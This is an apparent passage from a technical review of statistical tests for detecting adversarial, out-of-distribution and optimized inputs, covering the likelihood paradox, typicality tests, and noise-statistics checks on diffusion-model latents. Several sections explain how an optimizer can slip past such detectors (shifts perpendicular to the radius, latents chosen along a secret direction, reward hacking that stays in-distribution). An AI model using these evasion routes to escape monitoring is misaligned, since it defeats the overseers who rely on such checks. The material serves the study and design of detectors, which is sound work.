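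High dimension alone doesn't make a dataset vulnerable to adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, to 3,136 pixels per image, slightly more than the number of coordinates in CIFAR-10. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 were still far easier to attack than classifiers for the enlarged MNIST, even after training on adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues attribute at least part of the difference to CIFAR-10's images being more spread out.

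In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how much concentration explains adversarial examples. They searched for a place to put a classifier's errors: a region that holds a fixed share of the images and has as few others as possible within the attacker's reach. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they found a region that held 14 percent of images, or 29 percent once they added everything within reach. By comparison, a leading robust classifier of the time erred on 13 percent of ordinary images and 53 percent of attacked ones.

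Prescott and colleagues searched only among half-spaces and did much better, finding a region that grew from 5.2 to 6.3 percent. On artificial Gaussian data, where the exact answer is 84.13 percent, the same method gave 84.18 percent. They conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these image sets.

Their version of the isoperimetric inequality for unequal variances suggests why. It divides ε by the largest standard deviation in any direction. If ε is 7 and the error rate is 1 percent, practically every input is within ε of an error when all standard deviations are 1. If one direction has a standard deviation of 10, the inequality guarantees this for only about 5 percent of inputs, because the errors could all lie at the far end of that direction, out of reach of most inputs.

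Real classifiers' errors don't lie in such a half-space. Gilmer and colleagues constructed one for MNIST, along the direction in which the digits vary most. It held 1 percent of images and was 6.59 units from the average image. An ordinary network they trained misclassified 0.7 percent of images, yet its errors were on average only 1.3 units away.

A weakness of these measurements is that they ignore labels. The best half-space may contain images that any person or classifier would recognize easily, so no realistic training method would produce errors there. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) considered only regions where people disagree about the labels roughly as much as they do for images that classifiers actually get wrong. For a classifier that errs on 8 percent of CIFAR-10 images, this lowered the estimated ceiling on accuracy under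 attack from 90 to 82 percent. The best trained classifier reached 66 percent. Ambiguous images therefore explain part of the gap but leave a substantial part unexplained.

Much better classifiers may be possible. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a tiny fraction of the available volume. (They call this concentration too, but here it helps the defender.) People recognize images despite small perturbations, which suggests that natural images are concentrated in this way. A tester could use the same structure, because a small step in the wrong direction would take an image out of that volume.

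### What a small perturbation does to the statistics

A toy calculation shows why a global statistic can miss an attack and why a better one might detect it. Suppose images were standard Gaussian vectors with 3,072 coordinates. If colour values have a standard deviation of a quarter of their range, moving every value by 8/255 of that range moves each coordinate by about an eighth of a standard deviation. The perturbation has a length of about 7.

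If an adversarial perturbation of length 7 is at right angles to the image vector, then by Pythagoras' theorem it increases the radius from √3072, or 55.43, to √(3072 + 49), or 55.87. This increase of 0.44 is less than the radius's standard deviation of 0.71. A two-sided radius test that flags 1 percent of ordinary images would flag about 2.6 percent of the attacked ones.

An attacker can easily make the shift perpendicular to the radius. Only one of the 3,072 directions points straight outwards, and a direction chosen without regard to the radius is almost always nearly perpendicular to it. A shift of 7 outwards would change the radius by about ten standard deviations, but the attacker has no reason to choose that direction. Other smooth statistics are similar. To a first approximation, each changes only with movement along a single direction, so a test that checks a hundred of them still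 leaves 2,972 directions that change none of them.

Real images have a structure that this model lacks. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the differences between them vary little. To imitate this, give 1,000 of the 3,072 directions a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, and measure the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations along each direction. Its square averages 3,072 for ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 78. The effect of a perturbation of length 7 now depends on where it points:

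| Direction of the perturbation | Added to the squared distance | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 1,000 low-variance directions | 4,900 | 62 |
| Spread evenly over all 3,072 | about 1,630 | 21 |
| Only the 2,072 high-variance directions | 49 | 0.6 |

An attack that ignores the structure of the images is easy to detect, even though the perturbation is no longer than before. On MNIST, for example, Gilmer and colleagues placed a second half-space along a direction in which the digits barely vary. The average image was only 0.084 units from it, but just one image in 10,000 lay inside. If a classifier mislabelled everything in that half-space, attacks would need only tiny changes, and a test for images inside it would catch them with almost no false alarms.

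An attacker who knows about the test can stay in the high-variance directions if the classifier also has errors close enough to reach in those directions. Whether it does is an empirical question, and early results aren't encouraging for testers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten proposed detectors and concluded that the properties thought to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not intrinsic to them.

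### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that, if computing time doesn't matter, the advantage of detecting attacked images over classifying them correctly is at most a factor of two in distance. Many researchers had turned to detection because it looked easier.

He treats a detector as a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance d on an image if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within d of it. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance d/2:

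1. Run the detector on the image, which an attacker may have moved by up to d/2. If the detector gives a label, use it.
2. If the detector rejects the image, search everything within d/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and use that label.

The search must succeed, because the detector accepts the original image, which is within d/2 of the attacked image. The label must also be right. Any image the search finds is within d/2 of the attacked image, so by the triangle inequality it is within d of the original, where the detector accepts nothing that it labels wrongly. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

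For a neural network, the search is too slow for this classifier to be practical. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A detector that implies a classifier far better than any known one is therefore suspect.

This check uses a lower bound on the detector's robust accuracy, which is 100 percent minus the sum of its false positive rate, miss rate and ordinary error rate. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20, 19 and 5 percent against attacks of Euclidean length up to 4, so its bound was 56 percent. It therefore implies a classifier with at least 56 percent accuracy against attacks of length 2, when the best that Tramèr knew of had 10 percent. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. Most had been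 tested against only a fixed set of attacks, but their designers had treated the results as if they covered every attack.

Defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the predicted factor of two. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39 percent against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37 percent at twice that size, 8/255.

The reduction doesn't prove that a surprising result is false, since the detector might be a breakthrough. It also doesn't rule out a test that catches only attackers who don't know about it, because robustness at distance d covers every perturbation of that size. A typicality test could catch nearly all careless attacks without implying a better classifier. The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels the attacker replaces,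 doesn't obey it.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that every learnable classification task has either a defence that withstands all attackers with less than about the square root of the defender's computing power, or a single attack that defeats all defenders with less than about the square root of the attacker's. These defenders give wrong answers on the attack's inputs and can't tell them from natural ones. Using public-key encryption, they construct a task that has such an attack, so no typicality test within the defenders' computing limits could detect it. This either-or result can fail for generative tasks, where a question has many valid answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a generative task where a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can withstand attackers that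 defeat every model fixed in advance.

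## Benchmark evidence: unfamiliar data that nobody optimized

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs or speech, so a tester has to learn it from examples. Researchers have had to find out by experiment which statistics still work when the reference distribution is only a trained model. In most of these experiments, they train a generative model on one dataset, then measure how well a statistic separates new samples of that dataset from samples of another. The second dataset is usually a standard collection assembled for a different purpose. Nobody optimized its samples for an objective, so these benchmarks measure only how well a test detects out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data from a distribution other than the reference distribution.

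### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a model that has learned what ordinary images look like can give strange ones a higher density. This is a problem for using likelihood, the obvious statistic, to detect unfamiliar data. Bishop proposed in 1994 that a classifier could refuse to judge images with a low density, but strange images with a high density would pass that test.

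"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" (Nalisnick et al., 2019) reports likelihoods from Glow, a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns an image into a latent of the same size. The log-likelihood of an image is the log-density of its latent under a standard Gaussian, plus a term measuring how much the network stretches the space around the image. It is usually reported in bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of colour values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, while images of house numbers from SVHN, a dataset the model had never seen, averaged 2.39. Over 3,072 colour values the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house number about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density of a typical photograph of the kind it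 was trained on.

The whole histogram of house numbers had shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images don't explain the result. The same thing happened with PixelCNN and with a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses images into a latent representation and reconstructs them. It also happened when a model trained on images of clothing was tested on handwritten digits. But when the datasets were swapped, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood, as one would expect. The effect also seems to depend on the kind of data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that tabular data seldom shows it.

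House numbers still had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. The volume term had seemed to be the cause because, when it varied between images, house numbers had slightly lower latent densities and only their higher volume terms gave them higher likelihoods.

### The typicality test and its results

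In 2019 the same group offered typicality as the explanation. The model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned high density to house numbers but never generated anything resembling one, just as a Gaussian practically never generates the zero vector. Choi, Jang and Alemi had considered this explanation in *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) and judged it not crucial.

The typicality test from Nalisnick and colleagues compares a batch's average negative log-likelihood with the average over the training images. They drew 50 batches of the same size, with replacement, from 5,000 images that the model did not train on, and set the test's threshold at the 99th percentile of these batches' distances from the training average.

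The threshold is rough because the 99th percentile of 50 numbers is close to the largest of them. The measured false positive rates ran from 0 to 5 percent, and were about 1 percent for the model trained on CIFAR-10. With that model, the test flagged 42 percent of house-number batches at a batch size of 2 and all of them at a batch size of 10.

In theory, the test should compare a batch with the model's entropy rather than the training average. Nalisnick and colleagues estimated that entropy by averaging over images that the model generated. With a model trained on clothing, this version never flagged images of letters (the NotMNIST dataset), even in batches of 25, while the version that uses training data flagged every such batch. So the test that works compares a batch with real data. A standard t-test for a difference in average log-likelihood did about as well, flagging 44 percent of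 pairs of house-number images. The method seems to be useful because it checks for deviations in both directions.

The need for batches also counts against typicality as a full explanation. The test missed more than half of the pairs of house-number images. If CIFAR-10 images lay in a thin shell, as Gaussian vectors with 3,072 coordinates do, a single image would be enough, because their log-likelihoods would have a standard deviation of about 57 bits and a gap of 3,300 bits would be 58 standard deviations. But CIFAR-10 contains both plain and cluttered pictures, so their likelihoods vary widely and overlap with those of the house numbers. Averaging over ten images reduces this variation enough to separate the two datasets.

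Increasing the batch size doesn't help when the averages agree. With the CIFAR-10 model, the test rejected only about 20 percent of 150-image batches from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes of object. A simple explanation is that both sets consist of small photographs of everyday things. Nalisnick and colleagues instead attribute the result to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two sets have different classes. For the model trained on celebrity faces, no threshold could have caught the CIFAR images without also flagging new faces.

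The choice of model matters as much as the data. A PixelCNN trained on clothing images gave letters almost exactly the same likelihoods as clothing, so the test flagged only about 1 percent of letter batches at every size. With a variational autoencoder trained on the same clothing images, the test flagged 99 percent of batches of two letters. A kernel two-sample test, which compares the images themselves with training images, did detect the letters in the PixelCNN experiment, catching every batch of 10.

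### The annulus method

With a flow, the tester can check typicality more directly by converting an image to its latent and applying the radius test to the latent. Choi, Jang and Alemi introduced this approach, called the annulus method, and Nalisnick and colleagues ran a batch version of it alongside their own test. The table gives the percentage of batches that each test flagged using Glow, at batch sizes of 2, 10 and 25.

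| Training data | Foreign data | Typicality test | Annulus method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42 / 100 / 100 | 9 / 19 / 35 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64 / 100 / 100 | 87 / 100 / 100 |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 78 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 2 / 16 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 / 20 / 74 | 3 / 15 / 57 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 14 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Clothing | Letters | 8 / 69 / 100 | 96 / 100 / 100 |

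The annulus method never detected the handwritten digits but was far better than the typicality test at detecting letters. This is partly because it ignores the volume term, where house numbers differ most from CIFAR-10 images, and partly because training a flow doesn't guarantee Gaussian latents. The method is better justified when an image generator starts from a latent that the tester can inspect, because the reference distribution is known exactly and no network has to recover the latent.

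### Why foreign images can be more likely

House numbers are simpler than the pictures in CIFAR-10, with smoother surfaces and fewer edges. According to the review *Machine Learning* (2025), this can raise their likelihood because the directions in which training data barely vary dominate the likelihood. An image from another dataset that lies closer to the centre along those directions scores higher than real data.

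Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a formula that makes the role of simplicity exact. Let P be the ordinary data, Q the foreign data and P_θ the model. The average log-likelihood of ordinary data minus that of foreign data is

D(Q‖P_θ) − D(P‖P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P).

With a perfect model the second term is zero, and the remaining quantity determines whether a typicality test is consistent. Unfamiliar data then receive a higher average log-likelihood than ordinary data if their entropy is lower by more than their divergence from the model, so even a perfect model can show the paradox.

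The 2018 results for Glow allow a rough estimate of the divergence. A model trained on house numbers encodes new ones at 2.06 bits per dimension, so their entropy can't be higher than that. The model trained on CIFAR-10 encodes them at 2.39. The difference is a lower bound on D(Q‖P_θ) of about 1,020 bits, or 700 nats, per image. Reliable detection of single samples requires at least 4.2 nats. House numbers are therefore very far from the CIFAR-10 model's distribution, but their low entropy cancels the divergence in the likelihood, which is all that a likelihood test uses. A tester who also had the house-number model could avoid the cancellation by comparing the two likelihoods.

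Kim and Yoon also tested the formula by adding faint Gaussian noise to the house-number images, which raises their entropy. Once the noise had a standard deviation of about 1 percent of the pixel range, a plain one-sided likelihood test separated the noisy images almost perfectly from CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the models instead, and Laine and Tomlin's experiment shows that even a model of exactly the right form can put probability where real data never fall. Wang and colleagues offer evidence against blaming the models. They fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10, and its likelihoods did even worse on house numbers than a deep network's, with an AUROC of 0.02 against 0.16. They suggest that high-dimensional geometry explains the failure better than a defect in deep models does. I don't think this settles it, since a single Gaussian is a very poor model of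 photographs and its failure fits Zhang's account just as well.

Better models haven't removed the paradox so far. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained a continuous flow, which carries noise to images along smooth paths. Such models are much more capable than Glow, but this one's likelihoods still had an AUROC of only 0.105 for house numbers against CIFAR-10.

### Correcting the likelihood or replacing it

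If simplicity is the confounder, one can try to correct for it. Serrà and colleagues proposed measuring an image's complexity by its file size after ordinary PNG compression. Their score is the number of bits per dimension that the model needs to encode the image, minus the number that PNG needs, so an image looks anomalous if the model needs more bits than expected from its PNG size.

The results vary widely between models. For models trained on celebrity faces and tested on house numbers, Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 1.00 for a score of this kind with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. Kim and Yoon got 0.80 with a residual flow, and Bomatter and colleagues got 0.08 with their continuous flow. Any one of these results would mislead a tester about the other two models.

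The white-noise test of Wang and colleagues drops the likelihood altogether. It predicts each colour value of an image from the ones before it and keeps the prediction errors, scaled to unit variance. For images like the training data, these errors should be uncorrelated. For foreign images the predictions miss some of the structure, and the errors remain correlated. The statistic is

Q = d · Σ ρ̂ₗ²,

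where d is the number of colour values and ρ̂ₗ is the correlation between errors l places apart. The sum covers only the distances that correspond to pixels in the same column, where images are likely to have structure left over. If the errors are uncorrelated, each term adds about 1 to Q, however large the image is. A correlation of 0.1 adds about 31 when d is 3,072. The test therefore also gains from high dimension, but it uses a different regularity from the one that fixes the radius.

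This test needs only the model's average prediction for each value, which is easier to learn than a full density. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.83 for house numbers and 0.97 for faces, compared with 0.69 and 0.77 for the two-sided likelihood test.

Density-of-states estimation, which Morningstar and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds other statistics to the likelihood. For a flow, these are the latent's log-density and the volume term. The tester estimates how common an image's value for each statistic is among training images and adds up the logarithms of these estimates, so an image scores as anomalous if any of its values is unusually high or low. In effect, this is a typicality test with three statistics. *WAIC, but Why?* proposed training several models and penalizing images on which their likelihoods disagree. Nalisnick and colleagues couldn't reproduce its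 reported success. Bomatter and colleagues couldn't either, because their five models disagreed about as much on ordinary images as on foreign ones.

### Testing one image at a time

A hidden optimizer might produce only one sample, so tests that need a batch are of limited use. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2024), in *Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning*, attribute the weakness of single-sample tests to the statistic's wide variation among ordinary samples, which averaging over a batch removes. They therefore group each test image with its nearest neighbours among the other test images and test the group. To find the neighbours, they use features from contrastive learning, which trains a network to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. With ten images per group, the AUROC was 0.90 for house numbers against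 CIFAR-100, but close to 0.5 for most pairs when the ordinary data were Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories.

This works only if anomalies have other anomalies near them. In the benchmark they do, since the test pool contains thousands of foreign images. A lone optimized image among ordinary traffic would have ordinary neighbours, which would dilute the evidence.

To get a large sample from one image, Bomatter and colleagues run their flow backwards to obtain the latent and treat its 3,072 entries as draws from a standard normal distribution. They then compute two statistics. The first, Anderson–Darling, measures how far the sorted entries depart from a bell curve. The second measures how uneven the power spectrum is by dividing its standard deviation by its mean, a ratio close to 1 for white noise. They convert each statistic to a percentile among ordinary images and keep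 the higher percentile. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those of older methods on the same model.

| Training data | Foreign data | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | PNG correction | Latent noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
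| Faces | House numbers | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

The typicality test does worse than chance at detecting faces when the model was trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihoods of faces fall in the middle of CIFAR-10's wide range, so faces look more typical than most CIFAR-10 images. Kim and Yoon found the same with their residual flow, where the test scored 0.36. Their version of the annulus method scored 0.93 on house numbers but only 0.006 on clothing when the flow was trained on handwritten digits. It rated nearly all the clothing as more typical than the digits.

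A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be useless at strict thresholds. Bomatter and colleagues looked at the images that typicality ranked as most anomalous in the comparison with house numbers and found ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds. At a threshold strict enough to raise only a few alarms, all of them would have been false. The latent noise test ranked some house numbers near the top, but it also flagged CIFAR-10 pictures with large plain areas, because the flow fails to turn those areas into proper noise.

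The latent noise test would catch all the artificial vectors in the theory section, including the one made of 1s and −1s in random order, because its entries don't follow a bell curve. It would rarely detect a latent that someone picked from a million random ones for its component along a secret direction. Picking a latent this way shifts each of the 16,384 entries only slightly, so the bell curve and the spectrum stay almost unchanged.

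Another recent statistic comes from diffusion models, which learn the slope of the log-density at each point. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a ratio that compares this slope with the curvature. For a Gaussian, the ratio is close to 1 on the shell. It may differ for other data, so the tester looks for departures from the value for ordinary samples.

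Speech gives a harder test, because the anomaly can be one wrong sound in an otherwise normal sentence. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a speech generator to find mispronounced sounds in recordings of 78 children. They converted each sound back to noise and checked the radius of the result. This gave an AUROC of 0.58, which fell to 0.39 when they scored each sound relative to a second condition, although that correction helped most of their other measures. Measuring how straight the path back to noise was gave 0.74. A method based on speech recognition, which has learned what the sounds should be, reached 0.92.

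### Large batches and imperfect models

Larger batches make small differences easier to detect, including differences between the model and real data. Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan (2026) measured this effect in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained probabilistic circuits, which are models built from sums and products of simple distributions so that many probabilities can be calculated exactly. The training data was one class of records from a table, such as census data, and the other classes were treated as unfamiliar. They then ran a typicality test with a nominal false positive rate of 5 percent, using samples from the circuit as the reference.

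On new samples from the circuit, the false positive rate stayed at about 5 percent for every batch size. On real records of the ordinary class, it rose from 5 percent for single records to 9 percent for batches of 100 and 75 percent for batches of 1,000. The test flagged 85 percent of foreign batches at that largest size, so an alarm was only weak evidence that a batch was foreign. The paper's own test, which compares likelihoods at many points inside the circuit, had 18 percent false positives and caught every foreign batch. But its false positive rate reached 82 percent on full-size images of handwritten digits, which the circuits model less accurately.

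Nalisnick and colleagues avoid this by setting the threshold with real images, but their version can still miss optimization. It measures distance from the training average, and models fit their training data slightly better than new data. For Glow on CIFAR-10, training images averaged 3.386 bits per dimension and new ones 3.464. As batches grow, the threshold shrinks towards the difference, 0.078, but not below it. Any batch that averages between 3.308 and 3.464 therefore passes, however large it is. An optimizer could raise the log-likelihood of every image by up to about 480 bits without triggering the test. Measuring distance from the average of new images would fix this, at least for shifts in the average.

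### What separates the datasets

An optimizer usually starts from an ordinary sample, or picks among ordinary samples, and changes whatever its objective rewards. Two image collections also differ in things like cameras, subjects, cropping and compression, so a statistic can score well on a benchmark by detecting any of these differences.

Wang and colleagues replaced the neural network in their white-noise test with a linear formula that predicts each colour value from earlier ones. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.83 to 0.95, and with faces as the ordinary data it was 0.99. Simple correlations between pixels are therefore enough to tell these datasets apart, so success on them doesn't show that a model has learned what the images depict.

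Image preparation can matter even more. According to Bomatter and colleagues, Heng and colleagues reported that a diffusion-based detector separated CIFAR-10 from celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.999 when they enlarged the smaller images, but 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging blurs images, and the detector had been picking up the blur.

Some of the best recent scores come from measuring similarity to the training images, not from typicality. Kim and Yoon use a separate network, trained on ImageNet, to measure how much each test image differs from the training images. They add noise to the image in proportion to that difference and then compute the likelihood. This method scored 0.99 at separating house numbers from CIFAR-10. The similarity measure alone did at least as well on nine of their ten pairs of datasets, and feeding the flow pure noise of the same strength worked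 about equally well. Such a score depends on what the separate network has learned about visible content, and an optimizer may leave that content unchanged.

For these reasons, a test's score on house numbers is weak evidence about whether it would detect an optimizer. Even a test with a low score might detect one, since a search can disturb statistics that happen to match between two collections of photographs.

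Corrupted images are somewhat closer to the case of interest, because each one starts as an ordinary image and undergoes a known change. Bomatter and colleagues tested 19 kinds of corruption of CIFAR-10. The typicality test detected added Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 1.00, but it did about as well as guessing on motion blur (0.53) and slightly worse than guessing on JPEG compression (0.44) and elastic warping (0.46). Their latent noise test scored 0.91 on Gaussian noise, 0.90 on motion blur, 0.97 on JPEG compression and 0.74 on warping. If these results carry over, a likelihood-based typicality test should detect an optimizer that leaves noise-like traces in an image but miss one that slightly warps its shapes.

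## Controlled experiments: optimized noise in image and video generators

With image generators, the tester knows the exact distribution of the starting noise, which avoids the main weakness of these benchmarks. Researchers can also optimize an ordinary latent towards an objective for a fixed number of steps and measure its statistics along the way. Any steady change in those statistics then comes from the optimization.

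Many of these generators are diffusion models, which contain a network trained to estimate the noise in a noisy image. To make an image, the sampler starts from pure Gaussian noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of, say, 50 steps, while a text prompt steers the estimates. With some samplers the starting noise determines the image, while others add fresh random noise at every step. Either way, one can collect all the random numbers in a vector z and treat the whole process as a function M that turns z into an image.

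To raise a reward r, which scores the image M(z), Tang and colleagues repeat the step

z ← z + ℓ ∇r(M(z)),

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to z and ℓ is the step size. The network itself doesn't change. They optimize the noise added at all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which comes to about 820,000 numbers instead of 16,384, because the reward rises faster when there is more noise to adjust.

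The extra noise also makes a radius test less sensitive. A shift at right angles to the latent must be about 36 units long to raise the squared radius by one standard deviation, compared with about 13 units for the starting noise alone.

### Statistics of Gaussian noise

The penalties that keep optimized noise looking random can also serve as test statistics.

The simplest penalty uses the radius of the noise vector, ‖z‖. Seo and colleagues penalize (‖z‖ − √D)², the squared distance from the Gaussian shell. *It's Never Too Late* instead uses the log-density of the radius, (D − 1) ln‖z‖ − ½‖z‖² plus a constant.

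Another penalty looks at the histogram of the entries. If μ, σ, γ and κ are their mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis, *InpaintSLat* adds

31.6 μ² + 10 (σ − 1)² + 3.16 γ² + (κ − 3)²

to the quantity it minimizes. Skewness measures how lopsided the histogram is, and kurtosis how heavy its tails are. For 16,384 random numbers the kurtosis has a standard deviation of about 0.04. A vector of 1s and −1s has a kurtosis of 1, which is about 50 standard deviations too low.

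Tang and colleagues cut the noise into m blocks of k numbers each, z₁, …, zₘ, and compute how far the average block is from zero and how far the blocks' covariance is from that of independent noise:

M₁ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢ‖ and M₂ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ − I‖,

where I is the identity matrix. Two standard inequalities limit the probability that random noise would give values at least this large:

p₁ = min(1, 2 exp(−mM₁² / 2k)),

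p₂ = min(1, 2 exp(−½ m (√(1 + M₂) − 1 − √(k/m))²)),

where the large bracket in p₂ counts as zero if it is negative. They repeat the calculation for 100 random shuffles of the entries, normally with k = 2, and call the smallest result P(z).

The all-ones vector passes the radius test perfectly but fails this check by a wide margin. Its 16,384 entries form 8,192 blocks, each equal to (1, 1), so their average has length √2. This gives p₁ = 2 exp(−4096), which is less than 10⁻¹⁷⁷⁸. Shuffling the entries doesn't change the result because they are all the same.

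P(z) is the smallest of 200 bounds, not the probability of a false alarm. Because it is the smallest, ordinary noise typically scores about a quarter, by a rough calculation, rather than close to 1. A tester would have to set the threshold by scoring random noise, which is easy to generate here.

A serious drawback of shuffling is that it discards the order of the entries, so P(z) can depend only on which values the vector contains. For example, a vector that alternates between 1 and −1 has blocks that all equal (1, −1) in their original order, and its p₁ is as tiny as for the all-ones vector. After shuffling, the blocks look like random pairs of signs, and the vector passes the test. Tang and colleagues report a low P(z) for a vector made of four copies of one random block. This result is hard to explain from the formula, because shuffling scatters the copies.

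Seo and colleagues shuffle the entries too. Their isotropy penalty is the sum of the squared entries of the same covariance difference, divided by k and averaged over several shuffles. They intend it to catch local patterns, but for the same reason it can't detect patterns that depend on position. Their third penalty can. It applies a Fourier transform to the noise, sorts the spatial frequencies into B bands, and computes

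(1/B) Σ (P_b − P̄)²,

where P_b is the average power in band b and P̄ is the mean over all bands. For white noise, this number should be small.

The following table shows which artificial vectors of 16,384 entries would normally pass each kind of test.

| Vector | Radius | Moments | Shuffled blocks | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| 1 and −1 alternating | passes | fails | passes | fails |
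| 1s and −1s in random order | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Random noise sorted by size | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Best of a million random latents along a random secret direction | passes | passes | passes | passes |

### Brightening black animals

Tang and colleagues tested whether P(z) tracks real damage by choosing a reward that conflicts with the prompt. They asked Stable Diffusion for a black animal and optimized the noise for brightness, the average value of all pixels. Failure is easy to see because the animal stops being black.

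In one run with the prompt "black duck", P(z) fell gradually and was close to zero after about 20 steps, when the duck looked blue. After 50 steps the duck was white. Across 1,000 random seeds, two networks scored how well each image matched its prompt. On average, P(z) and both scores fell together.

That correlation alone is weak evidence, because any two quantities that change steadily during a run will be correlated. Tang and colleagues got more convincing evidence from a second set of runs, which penalized low p₁ and p₂. Brightness rose slightly more slowly in these runs, but the images stayed much closer to the prompt. At equal brightness, the penalized runs were more likely to keep the animal black, sometimes by making the background purely bright. So keeping the noise typical by this measure prevents some of the damage.

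Brightness is probably a favourable case for P(z), though. Making a whole image brighter is likely to push many noise entries in the same direction, and these shifts add up in the block mean. With 820,000 entries, an average of 0.005 instead of zero would lower P(z) to about 0.001. An objective that raised some entries and lowered others would leave the block mean unchanged. The published curves are also averages over many runs, so they don't show the test's power at a fixed false positive rate.

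### Rewards learned from human preferences

Tang and colleagues also optimized three rewards that other researchers had trained on human judgements of images. Without a penalty, P(z) fell much more slowly than it had for brightness. They suggest that strange images get low scores on one of the three, the aesthetic score, so optimizing it tends to avoid the noise that produces them. The penalty still helped a little, since optimizing the aesthetic score lowered the other two scores only when the penalty was absent.

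With the penalty holding P(z) steady, optimization still raised the average aesthetic score substantially, from 5.37 to 8.59, in about five minutes per image. Best-of-n sampling reached only 6.53 in ten minutes, which allowed about 300 candidates at two seconds each.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how detectable the optimization was in principle. If the scores of ordinary images follow a bell curve, the best-of-300 result implies a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the optimized images score, on average, about eight standard deviations above the mean. Under the bell-curve bound, such a gain requires a divergence of at least about 32 nats, far more than the 4.2 nats needed for reliable detection.

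A powerful test must therefore exist, and computing the aesthetic score is an obvious one. But a tester who doesn't know the objective has no reason to compute that score, and P(z) is not a substitute for it.

### Two kinds of reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring high on a measured objective without having the quality that objective was meant to measure. Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In out-of-distribution reward hacking, optimized samples leave the distribution the generator learned. In the other kind, the optimization exploits a loophole in the reward while the samples remain barely distinguishable from ordinary ones.

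Another of their experiments, a small one, isolates the out-of-distribution kind. They trained a diffusion model whose samples fill a flat ring with radii between 0.8 and 1.2, then rewarded samples for being close to a point about 2 units from the centre. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample lay outside the ring, which best-of-n could not have achieved. P(z) separated the two groups cleanly and was high for the original samples and near zero for the optimized ones.

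Seo and colleagues describe an example of the other kind as a remaining limitation of their video method. The network that checks whether a video shows the requested event can give a higher score without any meaningful change in the video. Typicality tests can do little to detect this, because some ordinary noise will raise the score this way by chance, and the optimizer only needs to find it.

Whether an image is out of distribution also depends on the reference distribution. A white duck is an ordinary output for Stable Diffusion overall, but a strange one if the prompt asked for a black duck. A tester who examines images therefore needs to know the prompt. The starting noise has the same distribution for every prompt, so a tester can examine it without knowing the prompt.

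### Possible and impossible events in video

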